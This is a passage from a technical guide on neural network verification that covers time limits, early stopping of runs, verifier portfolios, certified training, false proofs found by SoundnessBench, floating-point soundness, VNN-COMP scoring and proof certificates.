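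The attack comes first because branch and bound alone is slow to refute a false property, as the example in the first section showed. Bounds that take little compute come next because the complete search has to start from them anyway.

Ladner and colleagues describe a longer sequence for NNV. The tool first runs the network on a fixed number of samples, then computes loose sets, then tries a tighter enclosure, and finally runs the exact analysis. Agate instead runs its attack and its complete search at the same time, which makes sense if the hardware would otherwise be idle.

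SuperSimple stops after the first two steps, so its results show how many instances those steps can decide without a search. It computes linear bounds twice, first with fixed slopes and then with slopes that it adjusts to tighten the bounds. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, it decided 1,551 of 3,373 instances (46%), while the winner decided 94%.

| Result | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple's total as a share of α,β-CROWN's |
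|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 | 85% |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 | 27% |
| All decided instances | 1,551 | 3,164 | 49% |

A simple attack found most of the counterexamples, so a user who mainly wants to find faults may need little else. For proofs, the more elaborate tool, α,β-CROWN, made a large difference. Its search does not explain all of that difference, because it also ran on a GPU and SuperSimple did not.

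SuperSimple's share could be much higher or lower on another set of instances. The safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, so it strongly affects the totals. When each benchmark counts equally, SuperSimple scores 665 points against 2,344, or 28%, although this also reflects penalties for 14 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Several image benchmarks exclude instances that simple bounds could prove, so the first two steps may decide a larger share of an ordinary set of test images.

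### Choosing the time limit

Competition time limits are a poor guide to how long a proof needs. VNN-COMP generally caps the total time limit for a benchmark at six hours, so each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances gets 116 seconds. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time and adjust the limits for it. In 2026, start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, so a ten-second limit without this adjustment may stop some tools before they start verifying.

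A short time limit can be enough if the instances are easy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, gives α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. In its main results, 1% of runs timed out on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on road signs and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. The TaxiNet runs used a machine without a GPU, so their higher rate may be partly due to the hardware.

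The value of a longer time limit depends on how many more instances the verifier decides. Kaulen and colleagues gave three verifiers 600 seconds for each of 500 instances on a small CIFAR-10 network. α,β-CROWN decided 193 instances and used 52 GPU hours, about 51 of them on the 307 runs that timed out. Each verifier decided only 11 to 15 more instances after the first ten seconds, so α,β-CROWN used more than three GPU hours for each additional instance it decided.

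More time helped more on a fully connected MNIST network, where α,β-CROWN decided 868 of 960 instances in 31 GPU hours. Only about half of that time went to timeouts. Here the tool spent up to 240 seconds, 40% of its budget, on a mixed integer formulation before it began to split. Results from a 100-second limit would have been misleading about what the tool can do. Because the length of this stage depends on the limit, a run with a longer limit may behave differently from the start.

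A practical way to find the right time limit is to run every instance briefly, then rerun the undecided ones with twice the limit, and keep doubling until a rerun decides too few instances to justify the extra time. Even with restarts, an instance run with limits of 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 640 seconds takes at most 1,270 seconds in total, which is less than twice the last limit.

How much more computing is worthwhile also depends on how the answer will be used. Deciding ten more instances out of 10,000 hardly changes an estimate of the share of robust images. But if a safety case needs one particular property, several days of computing may be reasonable, provided the search seems likely to finish, judging by the record.

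### Stopping a run before its limit

Kaulen and colleagues' early-termination method applies this reasoning to each run. Every ten seconds, it feeds measurements such as the number of open cases and the current bound to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. If the model's confidence that the run will time out exceeds a threshold θ, the method stops the run and records "unknown". Each ten-second checkpoint has its own forest of 200 trees, because the same bound means something different after 20 seconds than after 500.

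They tested the method with α,β-CROWN, Oval and VeriNet on up to eleven benchmarks. Among runs that lasted more than ten seconds, the method with θ = 0.99 recognised on average 84% of those that would have timed out and wrongly stopped 5% of those that would have finished. The average time saving of 64% given in the section on stalled runs is for the same threshold.

The threshold lets the user trade answers for time. On 500 CIFAR-100 instances, α,β-CROWN gave these results:

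| Stopping rule | GPU hours | Instances decided | GPU time for each additional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 343 | – |
| θ = 0.9 | 2.1 | 356 | 5 minutes |
| θ = 0.99 | 4.9 | 360 | 43 minutes |
| No early stop | 24.7 | 361 | 20 hours |

The method worked less well where it had few examples to learn from. On one MNIST network, α,β-CROWN decided 979 of 980 instances without the method, so there were almost no timeouts to learn from. Using the method saved 20% of the time but lost ten answers. With VeriNet on the small CIFAR-10 network, the method lost eight answers, about half of those VeriNet would have found after the first ten seconds.

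The reported savings also leave out the time needed to collect the training data. Kaulen and colleagues recorded complete runs and then simulated the early stops, training on four fifths of each benchmark's instances and testing on the rest. For CIFAR-100, running four fifths of the instances to the full limit takes about 20 GPU hours. Fitting a model takes less than a quarter of a second, so the recorded runs take up nearly all the time. The method therefore suits someone who will verify thousands of similar instances, such as every picture in a test set, but offers little to someone with a single difficult property.

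A verifier can plan its work on a single property by sampling that property's subproblems. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a classifier keeps its answer when any five pixels of a picture change arbitrarily. A 28×28 picture has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels. The tool samples subproblems of different sizes, measures how often its bounds prove them and how long this takes, and chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time. It verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool, although part of this gain comes from a new way to divide the problem.

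A user can apply the same idea by hand. If they divide an input set into 10,000 boxes, try 100 of them at random and prove 90 in two seconds each, the full run will take about five and a half hours and leave roughly 1,000 boxes to split further. If they can prove only two of the 100, the boxes are too large.

### Which remedies change the claim

When the diagnosis rules out simply waiting longer, a user can change the tool, the way the problem is divided, the property or the network. Before comparing the evidence for these remedies, it helps to know what a "holds" would mean after each:

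| Remedy | What a "holds" then establishes |
|---|---|
| More time, other settings or another sound verifier | The original property of the original network |
| Dividing the input set into parts that cover it | The same, once every part has a proof |
| Dividing the network and proving each part | The same, if the proofs fit together |
| Reusing an earlier search | The same, if every reused case is valid for the new problem |
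| Reducing ε or letting fewer inputs vary | The rule on the smaller input set only |
| Relaxing the limit in the property | A weaker rule |
| Retraining the network | The original property of a different network |

The first four options change only the verification effort. The other three change the claim being verified. They may be the right choice, but the user then has to state the new claim.

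### Other settings and other tools

Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and many call a solver that has dozens more. In 2022, König, van Rijn and Hoos used an automatic search to choose settings for the mixed integer solvers inside two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. They built a portfolio of configurations that complement one another, rather than looking for a single best one. This reduced CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and up to 10.3 for Venus. Such a speed-up saves a lot of time across thousands of instances, but in the worst case running ten times faster, like setting a time limit ten times longer, lets a verifier handle only about three more unstable neurons.

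Tuning takes many trial runs and some expertise. Konstantin Kaulen says he developed SuperSimple as a simple baseline partly because leading verifiers are hard to configure, and he and Holger Hoos wrote a 2026 paper on configuring α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT's developers do not tune their tool for individual benchmarks, yet it decided 2,637 instances in the 2026 competition's main track. A user without time for tuning can therefore get useful results from default settings.

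Running a second verifier often requires less work than tuning the first. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compares eight complete verifiers at their default settings on 79 networks, with 100 pictures for each. Five of the tools run on ordinary processors and three on GPUs. For ReLU networks without pooling layers, the results at ε = 0.012 were:

| Data and tools | Instances | Decided by at least one tool | Decided by every tool |
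|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five CPU tools | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, five CPU tools | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| MNIST, three GPU tools | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10, three GPU tools | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

The wide gap between the last two columns shows that the tools fail on different instances, but it overstates the benefit of a portfolio because one weak tool is enough to bring the last column close to zero. A user needs to know how many instances a second tool solves that the best one doesn't. König also calculates each tool's marginal contribution and finds that the top tools complement one another. The eight tools date from around the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so the best combination may be different today.

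A portfolio need not take more time than a single tool. If a verifier decides most instances within seconds or not at all, cutting its limit from 600 to 300 seconds loses few answers, and a second verifier can use the other 300. König notes that CPU tools can also run one instance on each core. A machine with 64 cores could work on 64 instances at once, while a GPU tool normally uses the whole GPU for one. However, adding tools also increases the risk of a wrong answer, because if a portfolio accepts the first "holds", an incorrect one from any of its tools can become the final result.

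### Dividing the problem and reusing earlier work

A user can divide the input set even if the verifier already does so internally. The parts can then run as separate jobs on different machines, and a crash loses only one part's results. Larger parts mean fewer jobs but looser bounds. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) treats the choice of part size as an optimisation problem. Its method checks how far a feature such as brightness can change by moving through the range in steps, and chooses each step's size by predicting its running time from those of earlier steps.

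If some parts remain undecided, the proofs for the others are still valid. A user who has proven 31 of 32 boxes can state exactly where the rule holds and concentrate on the last box. If the user instead reduces ε from 2/255 to 1/255, a proof covers only pictures close to the original, and the rest of the ε = 2/255 set, which surrounds them, remains undecided.

Compositional verification divides the network instead. The verifier first proves that the outputs of the early layers lie in some set S, and then proves that the later layers obey the rule for every value in S. Choosing S is the difficult part. In the first section's example, the early layer returns a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output is a + b. If S includes every pair with a and b between 0 and 1, the second proof fails because a + b could be 2. If S is restricted further to pairs where a + b is at most 1, the limit of 1.5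 follows immediately.

A failure in the second part therefore does not refute the property, because the early layers may never produce the value that breaks the rule. Duong, Shriver and colleagues apply this approach in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, which Ladner and colleagues cite.

Reusing the results of an earlier search can save time when a user has many similar instances. A search ends with a list of cases, each defined by which neurons are active, that together cover every possibility. The list still covers every possibility if the input set changes, so the next search can start from it instead of finding the same splits again. The new search must recompute the bounds for each case, because bounds from one input set may not hold on another. If the new input set lies inside the old one, however, the old proofs still hold and nothing needs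 to be recomputed.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses this technique to find which pixels determine a classification. Its method, FaVeX, repeatedly uses the verifier to check whether the class can change if one more pixel, or group of pixels, may vary. FaVeX was considerably faster than earlier methods on small fully connected networks, but it also handles pixels in batches and searches for counterexamples in a smaller space, so reuse does not account for all of the speedup. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that an earlier search ruled out.

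Deployed networks also produce such series. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) repeats the verification at 100 successive time steps for a small network that predicts human motion, as its input range changes. Reusing earlier work reduced the time to about a third of the baseline, and a further method reduced it to a tenth. If the weights change as well, earlier bounds no longer apply, and the tool has to adjust or recompute them.

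### Training a network that is easier to verify

Someone who controls the training can make later proofs much easier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares verification times for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Some had adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, and others had certified training, which tries to improve the guaranteed bounds.

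| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified with linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Same architecture, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Larger convolutional, certified with linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| Fully connected, certified with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one with adversarial training took almost 39 times as long to verify. The third has ten times as many ReLUs but took less time than the second. These times come from an older solver, but the comparison between the networks is still useful.

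The last row shows that certified training does not help every verifier equally. Training with semidefinite bounds, another kind of relaxation, left more than half of the neurons unstable. A user should therefore train with bounds similar to those the verifier will compute. Training can also target stability directly by penalizing each neuron whose computed range includes both positive and negative values.

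Most current methods train with interval arithmetic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe an early version that minimises

κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_ver

Here L measures the network's error on the training pictures, and L_ver measures the worst error that the interval bounds allow within ε of them. Setting κ = 1 gives ordinary training, and lower values give the bounds more weight. Two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, combine the guaranteed bounds with attacks, because the worst error the intervals allow is often far larger than any error the network can actually make within ε.

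Networks with certified training generally classify unmodified pictures much less accurately than networks with ordinary training. Comparing networks therefore requires both natural accuracy, the share of unmodified test pictures that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change within ε alters the result. If one network has 80% natural and 55% certified accuracy, and another has 74% and 62%, neither is better on both measures, and the choice depends on the application.

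Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched automatically for the settings that give the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy. Many of the combinations they found beat the published results for the same methods on both measures, so part of the accuracy loss in earlier work came from poor tuning. SABR generally did best where natural accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy mattered more. To limit computation, they compared settings with a fast incomplete verifier and used complete verification only for the final assessment. A practitioner can do the same after deciding how much natural accuracy the application requires.

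Certified training reduces the number of timeouts but does not eliminate them. α,β-CROWN timed out in 2,994 of 60,000 runs on the six image classifiers described in the first section, all of which had been trained with MTL-IBP.

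## Checking the answers that do arrive

A wrong answer from a verifier can do more harm than a timeout. After a timeout, the user knows that the property is still open and can test further, try another tool or restrict how the network is used. A wrong "holds" gives the user no reason to look again. A wrong "violated" does less damage, because running the network on the reported input exposes the error. VNN-COMP deducts points for a wrong answer but not for a timeout.

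### How an unfinished run becomes a proof

Branch and bound reports "holds" when no open cases remain, so the program must distinguish cases it has proven from cases it has dropped without proof. Suppose the bound calculation for one case runs out of GPU memory, and the program catches the error, drops the case and moves on. Once the list of open cases is empty, the tool prints "unsat" although it never examined part of the input set.

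The script that runs the verifier can introduce the same mistake. If it records "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample file, it records every crash as a proof. A user can test for such faults by running the whole pipeline on a hard instance with a very short time limit, on a damaged network file and on a property known to be false. None of these runs should end in "holds".

A verifier may also rely on another program that returns a wrong result. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs from 2026 are for the same benchmark, which is a further reason for caution.

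Sampling can lead to a false "unsat" even if the program works as intended. Suppose the property is that f(x) = |x| never exceeds 0.9 on [−1, 1]. A tool that ran the network only at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 would estimate a maximum of 0.8 and conclude that the property holds, although f(1) = 1. SobolBox's "unsat" answers carry this risk, which is why its developer calls them unsound. Ladner and colleagues' results for 2026 still list 204 of them in the same column as other tools' proofs. For networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a random search and never prints "unsat", because a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere.

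### Planted counterexamples

Errors in a verifier are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In a dispute, VNN-COMP's organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can count as correct if no tool finds one. SoundnessBench avoids this problem by planting counterexamples in advance.

For each planted counterexample, Zhou and colleagues choose a random point near the edge of the allowed input set and train the network to misclassify it. At the same time, they train the network on attacked inputs so that it classifies the rest of the set correctly. These aims conflict, and ordinary adversarial training produced no hidden counterexamples on the architecture they studied most closely. Two changes made the method work:

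- The training stops pushing the planted point further into the wrong class once that class leads by a small margin, because a larger lead makes the point easier for attacks to find.
- Each training round reuses attacked inputs from up to 300 recent rounds, because training only on new ones undoes what the network learned from earlier ones.

They then attack every network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 small networks. These are hard to find because they lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. On one network, whose properties allow each input to change by 0.5, moving a planted point by an average of about 0.0003 was enough to restore the correct class.

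Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these instances with a 100-second time limit. Every "holds" answer on an instance with a planted counterexample is an error.

| Tool | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh and vision transformers |
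| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None |

The last two tools did not support the vision transformers, so they were tested on 20 fewer instances. α,β-CROWN still gave seven false proofs, and NeuralSAT four, when they split inputs instead of neurons.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which contained an error in its rule for average pooling. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library assumed that the step from one window to the next always equals the window's width. For four values a, b, c and d and windows of two, a step of two gives the means (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2. A step of one gives (b + c)/2 as well. When the assumption was false, the library gave no warning and returned unsound bounds.

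The library's developers have since fixed the error, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, but its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

The pooling error also shows that two tools can return the same wrong answer. SuperSimple, too, builds on auto_LiRPA. A user who wants to check a result with a second tool should choose one that computes its bounds with different code.

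Passing SoundnessBench is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. PyRAT gave no false proofs on the average-pooling networks, but it also proved none of the ordinary instances on them. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the new cases in every round. On four small networks, the first false proof appeared only when the tools discarded between 38% and 45% of the new cases, so a tool that lost a third of them would have passed this test.

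Better attacks also make the benchmark less useful as a test of bounds. In 2026, for example, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for most of the competition's SoundnessBench instances, and those answers did not show whether its proofs were sound. Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks against stronger attacks as verifiers adopt them.

A user can also check the bounds by running the network on random allowed inputs and comparing each neuron's value with its computed range. A value clearly outside the range reveals an error, but random inputs can miss errors that affect only a small part of the input set. ACT includes such a check and still gave wrong answers in the competition.

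### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results together with missing counterexamples. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Answers counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
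| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Agate accounts for 84% of the total. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output, which made them invalid. This fits the scores, since all 254 of Agate's correct answers were proofs rather than counterexamples. Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended the tool's tests.

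If Agate's attack found real violations and the output code then corrupted them, many of the 955 answers may have been right that the property fails. Either way, these errors are much less dangerous than false proofs, because a user who runs the reported input will see that it does not violate the property. The published totals combine the two kinds of error, so they cannot show which tool is most likely to give a false "holds".

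The totals also miss any false proof that no other tool refuted. The organisers caught two errors from SobolBox, for example, but its other "unsat" answers remain unproven.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Even a verifier without programming errors can prove a property that fails on the deployed system, because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network rounds. In the common 32-bit format, the machine normally rounds the result of every operation to 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits.

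The result of floating-point arithmetic can depend on the order of the operations. Take the numbers 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, whose exact sum is 1. If a machine adds them from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216 and returns 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it returns 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. A verifier could therefore prove that the sum is at least 0.5 while the deployed program returns 0.

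Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if its bounds contain every result the deployed program can return. They prove that interval arithmetic and methods based on it can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed program's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This is difficult because the order depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the program handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, since the deployed network still rounds. Someone can also deliberately build a network so that rounding changes its behaviour, and none of the ten verifier configurations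 that Szász and colleagues tested was sound for every such network.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented inputs that exposed two verifiers as unsound because of rounding. On networks that nobody has manipulated, however, the effect may be too small to matter. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a robustness checker that is itself formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves, and certifies an input if

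margin > L × ε

Here ε is the straight-line distance between two pictures, not the largest change to a single value. Murray found false certificates on all three image networks, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit pictures found no false certificates. The search may have missed some, but on these networks most certified pictures passed the check by a margin far larger than the rounding errors.

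Murray's own method also covers rounding. In simplified form, it requires

margin > L × ε + D

where D limits how much rounding can change the margin for any input within ε. The stricter condition reduces certified accuracy. EMNIST, which appears twice in the table, is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Data | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit network | 32-bit network, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
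| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured differences to lower D, which otherwise assumes the worst case. The CIFAR-10 network loses so many certificates mainly because its inputs are much larger relative to ε, which makes D large compared with L × ε. Its size does not explain the loss, since the network for 62-class EMNIST has the same architecture. The method loses no certificates for networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic and certifies nothing for 16-bit networks.

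Methods that track rounding at every step can lose more certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray had set it to account for less rounding than a sound 32-bit analysis requires.

Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they make no such claim for GPUs. In 2026, PyRAT ran on the competition's GPU machine.

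Users of these tools can estimate the risk by comparing the proven margin with the size of the rounding errors. If the proven margin is 0.5, and switching the network from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic changes its outputs by about 0.000001, rounding is unlikely to matter. This comparison covers only the inputs that the user ran, so it does not prove that rounding is harmless. If the proven margin is also about 0.000001, it is safer to treat the property as unresolved. The numerical problems that can stall a solver are another reason to distrust such a small margin.

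### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also affects counterexamples. After VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results. One set required the output to violate the property exactly, and the other accepted outputs within 0.000001 of doing so. Only NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions between the two rankings.

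The tolerance had a larger effect on individual answers. In the 2025 competition report, Kaulen and colleagues give these counts of incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the main track:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Across the five tools, 433 answers changed from correct to incorrect, all of them proofs. This does not show that the proofs were false, because an output can come close to breaking a rule without breaking it.

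Allowing a tolerance when checking counterexamples changes the problem, so two contradictory answers can both count as correct. For f(x) = |x|, the property f(x) ≤ 1 holds on [−1, 1], so a verifier can prove it. If the rules accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, another tool can submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, because the output there exceeds 1. If they accept outputs up to 0.0001 short of a violation, the tool can submit x = 1, where the output is exactly 1.

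In 2026, the organisers therefore allowed no tolerance on inputs. They also ignored any output that a tool reported and ran the network themselves, with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. They then sorted the submitted counterexamples as follows:

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the allowed set | Breaks the rule exactly | Correct, and refutes other tools' proofs |
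| Inside the allowed set | Comes within 0.0001 of breaking it | "Correct with tolerance": no penalty, but refutes no proof |
| Inside the allowed set | Further away | Incorrect |
| Outside the allowed set | Any | Incorrect |

Under these rules, x = 1.00005 is invalid for the example above. The point x = 1 falls into the class with tolerance, so the proof that f(x) ≤ 1 stands. The fixed software makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' run also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might receive a different verdict on another system.

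Anyone who receives a counterexample should run it on the system they will deploy, with the same software and hardware, and record how far the output breaks the rule. If the violation does not appear there, the result is inconclusive rather than "holds", because the tool has not proven anything about the other inputs.

### Proofs that another program can check

A certificate lets a user check a "holds" answer, much as running the network on a counterexample checks a "violated" one. It records the proof in enough detail for a smaller, separate program to check, so the user has to trust only that program.

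For a branch-and-bound proof, the certificate can list the final cases and show, for each one, how to combine linear inequalities into a contradiction. Take the two-neuron network from the section on search:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie in [−1, 1] and the limit to prove is 2.5. If a and b are the outputs of the two neurons, a counterexample needs a + b > 2.5. The proof had three cases:

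| Case | What the checker adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | a = 0; b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2; half of x₁ ≤ 1; half of −x₂ ≤ 1 | a + b ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | a = x₁ + x₂; b = 0; x₁ ≤ 1; x₂ ≤ 1 | a + b ≤ 2 |
| Both active | a = x₁ + x₂; b = x₁ − x₂; twice x₁ ≤ 1 | a + b ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts a + b > 2.5. The checker confirms the sums and the straight-line bound on b, and that the three cases cover every possibility. It doesn't have to search or solve a linear program, because the certificate supplies the multipliers (here 1, 2 and one half). Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no common solution. If the verifier rounded the multipliers, terms such as x₁ may not cancel exactly, and the checker must include any remainder in its bound.

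The size of the certificates depends mainly on the number of cases. In the earlier example with 20 copies of this network, the proof needed 59,049 cases for a limit of 50 and about 3.5 billion for a limit of 40.5. If each case needs 200 multipliers of 8 bytes, the certificates take up about 94 MB for the first limit and 5.6 TB for the second. The checker also needs a rule for every technique that the verifier uses. If the verifier adds a cutting plane, for example, the certificate has to show that the cut is valid.

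Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. NeuralSAT's developers followed with *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) deals with verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. For these verifiers, a complete certificate must also show that the simpler network encloses the behaviour of the original.

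Ladner and colleagues cite all three works and describe mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal of the competition. For now, users of most verifiers cannot obtain a certificate. Zhou and colleagues point out that a certificate system built for one verifier cannot test the others.

A certificate covers only the problem that the checker receives. If the property file contains the wrong numbers, the checker will confirm a proof of the wrong property. If the certificate assumes exact arithmetic, it also doesn't establish whether the property holds when the deployed network rounds its calculations.

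After a timeout, a tool has no certificate for the whole property, but it could still export one for the cases it had settled. If the search on g stopped after the first case, the certificate would prove the rule wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which is half of the input square. It would not show whether the rule holds on the other half or how long a proof would take.

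## Reporting unfinished runs in numbers

A verification project usually ends with proofs, counterexamples and unfinished runs. Counting the unfinished runs differently can change which network looks more robust and which tool looks faster, even when the results are the same.

### What to state

A report should at least give the number of instances that ended in each of the six outcomes: holds, violated, unknown, timeout, out of memory and error. A single figure for "unsolved" instances is not enough. König gave the verifier VeriNet an hour for each of 2,500 instances on CIFAR-10 networks. VeriNet decided 841 of them, timed out on 59, ran out of memory on 200 and stopped with an error on 1,400. A reader who saw only "1,659 unsolved" might recommend a longer time limit, which could have helped with at most 59 of them.

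Outcomes also depend on the time and memory limits, so a report should give both for each run. With 3 GB, nnenum ran out of memory on 746 of König's 2,500 MNIST instances and timed out on none. With 30 GB, it never ran out of memory, but about 650 runs timed out. Most of these instances were too hard for the tool under either limit, although the first results suggest a lack of memory and the second a lack of time.

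A time limit is hard to interpret unless the report specifies whether it means processor time or elapsed time. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe the rules of SV-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify ordinary software. Each run gets 15 GB of memory and 15 minutes of processor time, summed across four processing units. A tool that keeps all four units busy therefore reaches its limit after 3 minutes and 45 seconds of elapsed time. Beyer and Strejček also name the processor and operating system, and the organisers publish the tasks, tools and results in a permanent archive so that others can repeat the runs.

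Hardware matters most when a comparison includes both CPU and GPU tools. König found that comparable cloud machines rented for $0.0464 an hour for the CPU tools and $2.176 for the GPU tools. At equal cost, a GPU tool gets about 77 seconds for every hour a CPU tool gets. On this basis, the GPU tools were still the better value in many cases. But on the MNIST networks with ReLUs, Marabou, a CPU tool, decided the most instances that no other tool could decide.

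A report should give the exact version of the tool, its settings and the number format (32-bit or 64-bit). The tool's name is not enough, because one name can cover several versions. α,β-CROWN, for example, has one version for general use and another that serves only to reproduce its competition results. The report should also specify whether the instances were a whole test set, a random sample of it, or a selection that left out the easy cases.

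### The range that timeouts leave open

The usual summary for an image classifier is certified accuracy, which counts every timeout as if the picture were not robust. The true share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and robustly, called robust accuracy here, may be higher. It lies in this range:

proven / total ≤ robust accuracy ≤ (proven + undecided) / total

The 60,000 runs on six image classifiers mentioned in the first section show how wide the range can be. Ladner and colleagues publish the results as background to a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per picture to check 10,000 test pictures on each network. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and Wide CNN-7 is a wider version of it. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

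| Pictures and ε | Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 34.60–35.92% |
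| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 28.35–32.36% |

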